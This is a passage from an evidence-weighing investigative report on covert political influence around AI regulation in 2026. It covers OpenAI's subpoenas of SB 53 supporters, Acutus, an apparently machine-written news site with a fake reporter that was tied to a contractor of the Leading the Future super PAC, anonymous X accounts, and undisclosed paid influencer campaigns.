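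Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for twenty years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, rather than set out to harass supporters of SB 53. Thezvi replied that Kwon could have apologised if the lawyers had overstepped, but instead called the requests routine. Kwon's defence shows that OpenAI's leadership stood by the subpoenas afterwards. It is weaker evidence of what anyone intended in August, because an executive has good reason during a lawsuit not to admit that the company's lawyers acted improperly.

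OpenAI's history also affects the starting odds. In 2024 the public learned that it had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares in the company. Johnston saw the subpoenas as the same tactic applied to outsiders. Achiam took a more hopeful lesson from the episode because OpenAI had reversed the policy once it became public.

The evidence makes it unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers only wanted to find out whether Musk was funding the groups. It doesn't show whether they were trying to intimidate the groups, learn about their lobbying or request as much information as possible, but the harm to the groups would have been much the same in each case.

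#### Which records would settle it

The most useful records would be the messages in which OpenAI and its outside law firm chose the recipients and drafted requests 6 and 7. A list of recipients with a reason to suspect Musk's involvement for each one would support Kwon's account. An email about keeping Encode busy until the vote on SB 53 would prove Calvin right. If the law firm drafted everything and OpenAI approved it without comment, Lee's explanation would be the best one.

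It would also help to know whether the company's policy staff took part. Several critics blamed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, because of his reputation for aggressive political work, but they offered no document connecting him to the subpoenas. A request from his team for the SB 53 messages, or a plan to share them with lobbyists, would be strong evidence that the lawsuit was partly a pretext.

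Outsiders are unlikely to see most of these records, because American law protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and only OpenAI can waive that protection. It does not cover the letters between OpenAI's lawyers and Encode's, so either side could publish them. Those letters would show whether OpenAI ever offered to narrow request 7.

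## A machine-written news site and anonymous accounts linked to Leading the Future

The subpoenas carried the names of OpenAI's lawyers, so their source was clear. In April 2026, two of the recipients, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, came across a news site that named no owner, editor or reporter. Johnston concluded that software had written almost all of its articles and that the site was probably serving Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation. In June, he helped link the network to two anonymous X accounts, one that mocked AI safety advocates and one that posed as an advocate.

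### The email from "Michael Chen"

The investigation began when a reporter who gave the name Michael Chen emailed Encode. Chen wanted a comment for an article about a Tennessee AI bill, to appear in a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin sent a screenshot to Johnston.

Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, lists what seemed wrong with the message. It gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms, and offered only a written interview. It came from a generic address, although Acutus claimed to have many contributors. Searches found no Michael Chen publicly connected to the site. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, classified the email as fully AI-generated.

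Chen contacted PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, before contacting Calvin. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email in which Chen asked the group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

The emails alone would not prove much, since some reporters prefer written answers and many people now use AI to draft their messages. The site provided much better evidence.

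### What the site's code and records showed

Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months. The articles covered subjects including AI policy, Senate races, drug prices, nuclear energy, cryptocurrency and franchising. The site's operators described them as "independent reporting" and invited experts to apply as contributors.

Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, which flagged 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so, and classified only three as human work. Johnston considers Pangram's claim of a near-zero error rate credible. The result would hold even if the error rate were much higher, since a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human articles would produce about two false alarms in 94, far fewer than the 65 articles flagged as fully AI-generated. The partly flagged articles are weaker evidence about Acutus, because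 a human reporter's draft might be flagged the same way if the reporter used AI to tidy it up.

The site's code supports the same conclusion without relying on a detector. The program that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser also contained the private screens on which its staff prepared stories, and Johnston used these to reconstruct the process. A staff member created a topic and filled in a field called "AI Background Context" with information for the AI to use in its questions and in the story. Another field took suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The staff member then pressed the "Generate Story Draft" button, and "Regenerate" if the result was unsatisfactory. Other tools extracted quotations from research notes and ran an automated editorial review.

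Code of this kind shows only what a site's staff could do, but Acutus had also left its story database open to the public, with a production log for each article. Some entries kept a passage's earlier wording in a field named "aiOriginalText", next to a suggested change. The logs also recorded when someone dealt with each problem the automated reviewer had flagged. In the median article, 44 seconds passed between the first and last of these decisions, and publication followed 10 seconds later.

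The 44 seconds may leave out some of an editor's work, because the log would not record a careful reading of the draft before the first click. But 42 of the 94 published stories still carried the automated reviewer's verdict "needs_revision". Perhaps nobody reran the review after making corrections, though an editor who cared about the verdict would probably have cleared it.

It is a little less certain that Michael Chen was a machine. The code refers to a "reporter agent" that uploads interviews, which would explain why Chen offered only written questions, but a person could also have sent AI-written emails under a false name. Either way, the recipients were misled about who they were dealing with. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of "a number of independent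 journalists". His interview appeared in an article on hiring by skills instead of degrees, eight days before a bill on that subject reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

Some of the quotations came from interviews, but many appear to have come from existing web pages. Others appear to have come from unnamed Republican strategists or Senate staff, whose remarks suited whichever interest the article favoured. Johnston suspects that someone typed these remarks in by hand. If so, a person decided what at least some of the articles would argue, even though software wrote the sentences.

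### From Acutus to Leading the Future

Since nothing on the site identified its owner, Johnston looked for people who had shared its articles. He found only four posts on X that linked to it. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and retweeted another. It would be quite a coincidence for someone unconnected to the site to be involved in half of those posts, though anyone can come across an obscure article.

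Other evidence pointed to Hynes. He is based in New Hampshire, and Acutus published a surprising amount about New Hampshire and neighbouring Maine, including articles on Maine's schools and drug policy. One article quoted him as an outside expert who praised the New Hampshire governor's plans to cut red tape in housing. His firm's clients include the state's home builders' association, which wanted those cuts, and PhRMA, the trade group for drug manufacturers. In January, Acutus published an article attacking the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a reform that PhRMA had lobbied for. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal log listed "PhRMA statements" as a source.

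The client matches are weaker evidence than they appear. Acutus wrote about so many industries that many public relations firms' client lists would match some of its articles by chance, and PhRMA, which spent a record $38.19 million on lobbying in 2025, is not an unusual client. The regional coverage is harder to attribute to chance, since a national wire service with 94 articles has little reason to publish several about Maine. Hynes also had experience mixing news and politics, having co-founded NH Journal, a New Hampshire news site, with other Republican operatives in 2010. This evidence suggests that Novus had some connection to Acutus, but it doesn't show whether Novus ran the site or paid to place articles there.

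Novus publicly lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, also runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto. According to Johnston, Leading the Future's websites share many legal and technical features with those of Targeted Victory's other clients.

| Link | Confidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus | Moderate | Whether Novus ran the site, paid to use it or only supplied it with stories |
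| Novus to Targeted Victory | High | What work Novus did, and whether any of it concerned AI |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | High | Whether Targeted Victory ordered any articles from Acutus, and for which client |

Linking Acutus's articles about AI to Leading the Future takes three steps, and because all of them have to hold, the link can be much less likely than any single step. To use invented numbers, if there is an 80% chance that Novus ran or used Acutus, a 50% chance, given that, that Targeted Victory was behind the articles, and an 80% chance, given both, that it was acting for Leading the Future, then the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%. The middle figure is low because Hynes routinely retweets messages that agree with Leading the Future's, including some by Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. He could be doing paid work,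 but the retweets are equally consistent with his holding these opinions and being willing to publish them unpaid.

The articles' opinions also add little evidence of a link to Leading the Future. Acutus criticised Anthropic and the states that regulate AI, both Democratic and Republican, as Leading the Future's allies do, but many people who oppose regulation would make the same complaints.

Johnston was careful in places, writing that if he was right, the super PAC "may be" using Acutus. But his headline says the super PAC "appears to be funding it", a stronger claim than the public evidence supported when he published it.

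### Leading the Future's explanation

Leading the Future responded in a post on X, reproduced in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the large AI companies. The network said it had not heard of the platform before the article appeared and did not use it. It said a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

Leading the Future's acknowledgement that one of its contractors used Acutus is stronger evidence of the connection than anything in the site's code. An organisation accused of using a fake newsroom has good reason to deny a link if it honestly can, so the acknowledgement is very probably true. It also makes Johnston's middle steps less important, because even if he was wrong about Novus or Targeted Victory, Leading the Future was employing someone who used the site.

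The statement did not identify the vendor or the articles it was responsible for. In principle, the vendor might have used Acutus only for other customers, such as a drug company, and Leading the Future might have dismissed the vendor out of embarrassment. The work more likely covered AI, because otherwise the network would have had an easy defence, which it did not use.

The credibility of the "without our knowledge" claim depends largely on who the vendor was. Political campaigns hire firms that hire other firms, so a client may see only a monthly summary of the coverage it paid for. If the vendor was a small subcontractor, the network's leaders could easily never have heard of Acutus. If it was Targeted Victory, the claim would be very hard to accept, because Moffatt runs both that firm and Leading the Future. Leading the Future did not name the vendor, which would have settled the question.

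The statement also left out who owned Acutus and whether the vendor had billed Leading the Future for the articles. A contract, an invoice or a brief with the network's talking points would show whether Leading the Future had ordered the articles. The admission comes close to proving that a paid contractor covertly produced political material, but it does not show that the client asked for a fake newsroom.

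Some later accounts of the affair went further than the evidence. Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor, although the network's statement did not mention Build American AI. PauseAI wrote that "the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI" and that AI companies seemed to be using their own models to smear advocates. Johnston had not established who owned Acutus. He had only wondered whether OpenAI's models produced the text, and nothing in the site's code or logs that he described identifies the model. (If it was OpenAI's, the operators may have broken OpenAI's rules, which forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying.)

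### PauseAI, John Sherman and the missing readers

About 15% of the articles on Acutus, or roughly 14, were about AI. Several blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. After an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Acutus quickly condemned PauseAI and described AI safety advocates as part of "anti-technology extremism".

The attack is an obvious common trigger, because any outlet that disliked PauseAI might have written such an article that week. But Chen had written to PauseAI about "anti-AI radicalism" in February, apparently before the attack. This suggests that someone at Acutus had already chosen the theme and then applied it to the news, but it doesn't show who. One reader commented under Johnston's article that the piece on PauseAI contained falsehoods and that Acutus left them in place after the reader pointed them out, but the comment didn't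 specify any.

The article about John Sherman shows how such a site can do harm. Sherman is a former broadcast journalist who hosts a podcast about the dangers of AI. He had suggested on the podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks, and any news outlet could fairly have reported and criticised the remark. Sherman also runs an unrelated video production firm. Acutus also named every client the firm listed, and reported that it had asked each one whether it knew of his statements and planned to keep working with him.

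None of the clients agreed to comment, but Acutus reported that one had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with him. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit and wrote that she "did not denounce the calls for violence". She had not replied to Acutus, so readers learned nothing about her opinion of the remark.

Hardly anyone seems to have read any of this. Johnston found almost no trace of Acutus in Google's results beyond the site itself, and the four posts on X came from fairly obscure accounts. A second reader commented that the affair looked more like the work of someone unprincipled who knew little about journalism than a master plan, and that the people most harmed were those tricked into giving interviews. This is a reasonable view of the site's effect on public opinion, but it leaves out the messages to Sherman's clients, which could have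 lost him business even if nobody opened the article.

The operators may have been aiming less at human visitors than at other publishers and AI systems. They let any publisher reprint the articles for free, gave AI companies' crawlers broad permission to collect the text, and added files meant to help language models read the site. In one of these files, they promised a "zero-hallucination editorial standard". A chatbot that picked up the articles could have repeated their claims to people who had never heard of Acutus, though Johnston reported no case of this.

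### Model Republic's own interest

Model Republic, which published the investigation, belongs to The Midas Project, the AI safety nonprofit that Johnston founded. He had good reasons to dislike the people he was investigating. OpenAI had subpoenaed him and his organisation eight months earlier, and he writes in the article that the industry's political machine had used an anonymous account to target him personally.

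Johnston's article mentions the anonymous account but not the subpoenas. Its text does not mention The Midas Project either, although the site's pages link to the nonprofit's social media accounts. The reader who played down the affair also asked who was behind Model Republic and where its money came from. Those are fair questions, because the article criticises Hynes for appearing as an expert without disclosing his interest.

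The most important findings do not depend on trusting Johnston. Model Republic linked to Pangram's verdict on the email and to the public data on the site, so any reader with some technical knowledge could repeat the count of unfinished reviews or recalculate the 44 seconds. Novus's client list and Hynes's posts were also public. Such evidence can disappear once the operators know someone has found it, so later checks may have to rely on saved copies. The best corroboration came from Leading the Future, which had an interest in disputing the article but instead said it had dismissed a vendor.

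Johnston's judgements about the articles deserve more caution. He estimated that more than a third of them read like paid advocacy for a particular interest. He coded the articles alone, already suspected the answer, and had no comparison group of ordinary trade publications, which also print a lot of one-sided material. The estimate may be right, but relying on it would require a content analysis with independent coders.

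### The anonymous accounts

Johnston had already clashed with an anonymous account when he came across Acutus. In the April article, he listed one called "Doomer Daylight" among the voices linked to Leading the Future, alongside Vlasto, Moffatt and Leamer. He also described an anonymous account, presumably the same one, that used AI-generated posts about him to simulate grassroots opposition to OpenAI's critics. The article gives no evidence of who ran the account, so it supports only low confidence that Doomer Daylight was part of the network's operation.

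In June 2026 Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, published a report in Lorenz's newsletter, User Mag. Lorenz had come to the subject when a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered her money to promote its message. According to Obsolete, the two reporters connected Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", that seemed to be on opposite sides of the argument.

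The first kind of account attacked advocates openly. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that material from the accounts included personal attacks on legislators who favoured stricter rules and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock critics of the AI industry.

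"John Doomer" wrote as though he feared AI. In a passage quoted by Obsolete, the report describes a post that answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The post appeared two weeks before the attack on Altman. Other posts called supporters of AI "assimilated", predicted an apocalypse within a year, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

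#### How strong the link to Build American AI is

The two summaries of the report make three different claims. The Tech Oversight Project's headline says that Leading the Future was "funding" the calls for violence, but its text says only that the accounts were tied to people connected to the super PAC. Obsolete says that the reporters connected the accounts to Build American AI. Someone who works for the network could run an account in their own time without anyone paying for it, and Build American AI could pay a contractor who ran one without the group's knowledge.

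Neither summary explains what tied "Doomers are dumb" or "John Doomer" to Build American AI. The only evidence either describes is who spread the accounts' posts. The Tech Oversight Project reports that these people were almost exclusively affiliates of Leading the Future, including Vlasto, and that Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who defended the subpoenas, also spread the posts.

Sharing an account's posts is weak evidence of controlling it, since people share what they find funny or agree with. The evidence is stronger if the account is so obscure that hardly anyone outside one organisation shares it, because that suggests the people sharing it knew the author or had followed the same recommendation. To show that Build American AI was responsible, an investigator would need something like a payment, a login or phone number that belonged to a contractor, or a participant's testimony.

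For the same reason, another of Johnston's findings is weak evidence of who was responsible. Obsolete reports that he documented automated accounts with sexualised profiles, several of them named Melanie, promoting posts from groups the network backed. Anyone can buy such promotion for anyone's posts, including a rival's, and some automated accounts share political material unprompted to look more human.

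If a vendor ran the accounts, as one used Acutus, the same questions arise about what its client knew. A second hidden operation would also make it less convincing to blame the first on a rogue contractor, because a client whose contractors repeatedly run such operations has either chosen them for it or failed to supervise them after a public warning. How much this matters depends on dates, because "John Doomer" was already posting before Johnston exposed Acutus.

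#### Whether the accounts were satire

The natural defence is that the posts were satire, which fits some of them. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the opinions of "Doomers are dumb", and cruel jokes from an anonymous account are still jokes. Mailing lint to a company's headquarters is not a serious plan for sabotage, and a reader who saw only that post would probably take "John Doomer" for a parody of an anxious activist.

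The assault rifle is harder to read as parody. Parody works when the audience can recognise it, and a threatening post from a supposed AI safety advocate looks much like a real one to anyone scrolling past. Such posts also posed a specific risk to advocates. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston pointed out that figures associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of inflammatory language for the attacks on Altman. If the super PAC was paying for such posts, it was adding to the rhetoric its own people blamed the other side for.

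That is the basis for the charge of a "false flag", an act committed in an opponent's name so that the opponent takes the blame. The charge requires an intention to deceive, which the posts alone cannot prove. It would be good evidence for the charge if someone who knew who ran "John Doomer" cited the account as an example of what AI safety advocates believe. A clear parody label on the profile would be strong evidence against it.

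Satire would also not excuse a hidden sponsor. A political group may pay for jokes about its opponents, but readers will judge the jokes differently if they seem to come from an anonymous amateur rather than an advertising campaign. The charge of undisclosed payment therefore depends on who paid, even if the posts were meant as satire.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Johnston and others call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". OpenAI rejects the description. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company says that it does not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group speaks for it. A spokesperson had told WIRED in May that OpenAI had given neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI "funding or any other support".

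Along with the denial, OpenAI said that groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing (Business Insider, 2026). Jason Wolfe, a researcher at the company, welcomed the statement but wrote that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future, and that people might reasonably remain sceptical. Employees had questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the network at a meeting in May.

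Nobody disputes that OpenAI's executives helped create the network. According to Obsolete, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took part in the first conversations about it with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the super PAC. Lehane had earlier helped build Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which it was modeled, and had worked there with Vlasto. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the new network. When Transformer asked, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it.

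Some of the network's funding is on record. The Tech Oversight Project says Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million was roughly a third of what the network had raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million between them, and The Tech Oversight Project also lists executives of Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the funders. Calling the network "OpenAI's super PAC" therefore leaves out its larger donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm has many AI companies to protect besides OpenAI. The Brockmans say they gave in a personal capacity, but Greg Brockman also told WIRED that the donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which makes it harder to treat them as separate from the company.

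#### The text message about funding

The most direct evidence against OpenAI's denial comes from Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer in a text message that four separate entities were funding his project, and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the work was divided, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Moffatt and Vlasto run Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

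Read literally, the two messages contradict OpenAI on both money and influence, and Leamer was in a good position to know. But he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, just as people in Washington say "a16z" when they mean its two founders. Public records can't show which he meant, because Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors. Its financial records could, as could a statement from Leamer naming the four entities he meant.

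Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Lehane told WIRED that he was not involved in the network's daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote that Leading the Future and the company's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". A list of bills on which the two took opposite sides would be real evidence of independence, since a company seldom pays a group to campaign against its own position.

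Members of Congress seem not to distinguish between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied to Roon that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. His account shows that OpenAI may gain or suffer from the network's influence without giving it any instructions, but it is not evidence that the company gives them. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, observed that when an executive donates personally, the company can disown the gift or take credit for it as circumstances require.

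Michael Page, the former OpenAI lawyer who challenged Kwon's account of the subpoenas, made a narrower claim. As he understood it, Leading the Future would not exist in its present form without Lehane, and Lehane could end it. Page offered to apologise if he was wrong, and Obsolete notes that nobody corrected him. Silence on social media is weak evidence, but his claim about Lehane's role in the group's existence fits what the Wall Street Journal and WIRED reported. His claim that Lehane could end the group remains a guess about Lehane's influence over donors who gave twice as much as Brockman and his wife.

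None of this connects anyone at OpenAI to Acutus. Kwon's sharing of posts is the only reported contact between an OpenAI executive and the anonymous accounts, and it does not show that he knew who wrote them. The company's executives can still be asked what they did once the stories were public. Obsolete raised the question of whether Lehane or Brockman had told the network to stop such tactics, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. Lehane has not objected to the fake reporter if he has kept to his policy of giving Leading the Future no feedback.

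## Influencers paid to promote AI industry messages

In 2026, three investigations concluded that someone was probably paying influencers to promote positions the AI industry favours. The January investigation relied on similar wording, the May one on a direct offer of work, and the November one on tracking links.

### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries such as China, much as it can with arms sales. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill. Nvidia had blamed AI "doomers" for earlier attempts to limit its exports.

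On 14 January 2026, President Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Over the next two days, twelve conservative accounts on X, ten of which had more than 200,000 followers, attacked the bill. Johnston compared their wording in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published by Model Republic on 17 January. Eight wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", and seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Three warned about Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two misspelled "AI" as "Al", with a lower-case L.

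Some of these similarities are stronger evidence of coordination than others. The Trump administration's own AI plan was called "Winning the Race", so conservatives had little need for a script to write about a race. The misspelling is much rarer than that phrasing. Several of the accounts also made the same factual mistake, describing the bill as the work of Democrats when every sponsor was a Republican.

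The influencers may still have copied each other. Both of the closest matches, the misspelling and the "Deep State" phrase, involve one account, "Not Jerome Powell", which posted at 5.30 pm on 15 January. By then, Joey Mannarino had published the misspelling and Ryan Fournier the phrase. Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, had also written that House Republicans were "being lied to", words that "Not Jerome Powell" used too. Whoever wrote that account's post could have produced all of these matches by borrowing from the other three, without an organiser. A shared briefing sheet is a simpler explanation, but because the matches all involve one account, they are weaker evidence for it than the same number of independent matches would be.

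Trump's decision explains why people were discussing chips that week, but not why a dozen accounts criticized a month-old bill that had received little attention. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, endorsed one of the posts with the word "Correct" that Thursday night, according to Axios (2026). He may have prompted some of the later posts, but nine of the twelve accounts had already posted by then.

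Johnston suspected a firm called Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that the firm recruited young conservatives to promote political campaigns and films without disclosing the business relationship. In March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that Influenceable was paying $1,000 or more per post against a plan to stop people buying soda with food benefits, and supplying the talking points. This history makes a paid campaign against the chip bill more plausible.

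Johnston found documented or apparent ties between Influenceable's earlier campaigns and six of the twelve accounts. Some of these ties are little more than praise for *Sound of Freedom*, a 2023 film that Influenceable promoted but millions of people saw, and support for a Texas politician whom its influencers had defended. Parscale's tie is stronger, because his company is a partner of Influenceable. Two other accounts had labelled posts about another film as paid partnerships, so their owners evidently take paid work, but they disclosed it that time.

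Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders Johnston could reach did not reply. He had contacted them on a Friday night and published the next day, so their silence means little. One of the twelve, the activist Laura Loomer, had previously denied being paid for her posts. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, told Axios before Johnston's article appeared that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". His statement defended chip exports and did not address whether Nvidia had paid anyone.

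Johnston had conceded that an ideological community might have shared talking points without payment, but others were less careful. Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions". Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* treated the copying as proven in its headline, although the posts were not identical. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a conservative news service, found the similarities striking but reported that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign.

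A month later, Johnston added in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that Gentry Gevers, one of the twelve, had recruited for Influenceable. He called this "not a smoking gun" because the same influencers may work for several firms or join a campaign unpaid.

He also described seven similar posts from five accounts, including Fournier's, opposing a Florida bill to regulate data centres. Two of the posts, sent to the speaker of the Florida House nine minutes apart, contained the words "kills high-wage data center jobs" and ended with the same emojis. Johnston noted that both waves of posts lasted 27 hours. That coincidence is weak evidence, because the length of a wave depends on which posts the investigator includes, and a hired firm has no obvious reason to work to a 27-hour schedule.

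No contract, invoice or admission has since linked any of these posts to a payment. The posts against Mast's bill probably drew on shared material, but the influencers could have used it without being paid. Mediaite's *Former MAGA Influencer Says MAGA Response to WHCD Shooting Is ‘Fake’* reported on a video in which Ashley St. Clair, a former conservative influencer, claimed that her old colleagues coordinate their messages through group chats and are all paid. A group chat alone, however, would be enough to spread a phrase and its spelling mistakes. The case against Nvidia consists mainly of its interest in defeating the bill.

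### Build American AI's offer to a journalist

*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* (Lorenz, 2026), published by WIRED, describes a campaign for Build American AI, the dark-money arm of Leading the Future. Lorenz had direct evidence of the campaign, rather than having to infer it from posts, because SM4, the influencer marketing agency running it, invited her to take part. She reported that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. One of them, Josh Murphy, said he had not responded to SM4's offer.

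An offer of this kind is much stronger evidence of coordination than similar wording. Independent people can arrive at the same argument or copy each other's phrases, but neither explains why an agency would offer a stranger money and tell her what to talk about. The offer also names the client, which the posts about Mast's bill did not.

Even so, a publicised offer does not prove that a campaign exists, because the offer can be fake. For *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, invented a consulting firm to test political influencers. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) reports that NewsGuard emailed 60 of them, offering up to $2,000 for a video supporting a congressional candidate on condition that they hid the payment. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the condition, and five declined.

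Besides the email, Lorenz had an explanation of the campaign's purpose from SM4's staff. Build American AI had provided a briefing document and sample messages, and finished advertisements had already appeared. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) reproduces parts of her article, including its account of videos by two influencers who post about family life, Megan Linke and Uche Madson. Madson told 412,000 followers that investment would help America lead in "AI innovation and job creation". The lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle used almost the same words in a video for an audience of 1.4 million.

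A viewer who had seen only Madson's and Strahle's videos would have had the same kind of evidence that Johnston had in January. In this case, a suspicion of shared talking points would have been correct. That is a reason to treat similar wording as a lead, but one case doesn't show how often such suspicions are wrong.

The campaign was mainly about China. Its early advertisements promoted American AI in general, and Lorenz reported that the second phase was to be "all about China". In one sample message, a parent had "just learned" that China might obtain her children's personal data and take American jobs. The message did not mention AI safety advocates, but it could still help the industry argue against them, because companies that oppose regulation often warn that regulation would let China win.

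The audience was also unexpected for a group with so many conservative allies. According to the briefing document, Build American AI had started with "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators and now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers. A parent who seems to have found the issue on their own may be more persuasive to such an audience than an industry group.

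Linke, Madson and Strahle all labelled their videos as advertisements but did not name the sponsor. The Tech Oversight Project called the videos "undisclosed influencer ads", but only the sponsor was undisclosed. Linke and Madson did not respond to WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project says that a Republican operative answered the magazine's questions about the campaign.

### How tracking links led to Urban Legend

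In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November 2026, Philip Dowdell connected more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing firm in Virginia. His evidence was the links in their posts, rather than wording or an offer. Two former Trump administration staff members founded the firm in 2020. Benton Institute's *Meet the Lobbyist Next Door*, a summary of an earlier WIRED investigation, put the firm's network at 700 influencers.

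Urban Legend pays for results. Axios' *Trump campaign enlisted influencer marketing firm* (2021) reported that it offered influencers fees for bringing its clients email sign-ups, donations and purchases. To work out what it owes, the firm has to know which influencer sent each visitor. The links Dowdell studied make this possible:

1. The influencer posts a shortened link, usually from the service Bitly, that appears to lead to an article.
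2. The link first opens an address at mycreator.studio, which contains one code for the influencer and another for the campaign.
3. That address forwards the reader to the article almost instantly, so few people would notice the detour.

Websites often track where their visitors come from. This campaign was discovered because an intermediary was doing the tracking instead of the site that published the article.

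Dowdell then had to show that mycreator.studio belonged to Urban Legend's operation. WIRED had identified exc.to as an address Urban Legend used in 2022, and exc.to links were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One influencer who used such links had confirmed to WIRED that they worked for the firm. Many of the newer links also ended in a tag that listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source.

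Dowdell also considered whether unrelated customers might be renting the same tracking system, as had happened with the "erased" apps on Twitter. He found that every link that named a source named Urban Legend, even if it also named another source. The evidence that the system belongs to Urban Legend is very good, though the firm could be letting someone else use it.

There is also good evidence that the influencers stood to earn money. Dowdell found terms promising creators "fees for Conversions" in a 2023 copy of Urban Legend's web application. The influencer Kaya Jones, who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to the firm. Another influencer, Xaviaer DuRousseau, told the Associated Press that he was paid through Urban Legend to promote a video series about Ukraine's president, according to People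 First's *How Progressives Risk Fueling the Right’s Playbook + The YouTube Election*.

This evidence does not show how much any influencer earned from a particular post about AI. An influencer paid per click might have earned nothing from a link that nobody opened, so Dowdell wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid. The links also do not show that Urban Legend told the influencers what to write, so the evidence is stronger for undisclosed payment than for covert direction.

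#### What the campaigns promoted

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links through mycreator.studio, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI, the latest of which ended on 10 November. He counted each web address the influencers promoted as a separate campaign, so a client who paid to promote five articles would count five times, and the two dozen campaigns could have come from a handful of clients.

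The most common AI campaigns either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and disloyal to the Trump administration, or supported the administration's policy on China and chips. Dowdell counted these two themes together, so the total includes more than attacks on Anthropic. Some of the other articles attacked "AI doomers", and most of the rest opposed regulation or defended the industry in other ways. Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI.

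Calling Anthropic "woke" is also different from attacking its views on catastrophic risk. One of the promoted articles, "Woke AI Exposed", appeared on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as left-wing politics in many kinds of companies. Such an article could have come from a long-running argument about corporate politics without any AI company being involved.

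Some news reports lost these distinctions. The summary of *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that all of the more than 80 influencers were paid to promote chip sales, but Dowdell's figure covers everyone who shared links from any of the AI campaigns. The summary of *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) is more cautious, saying that the influencers "allegedly" promoted the sales.

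### Who paid Urban Legend

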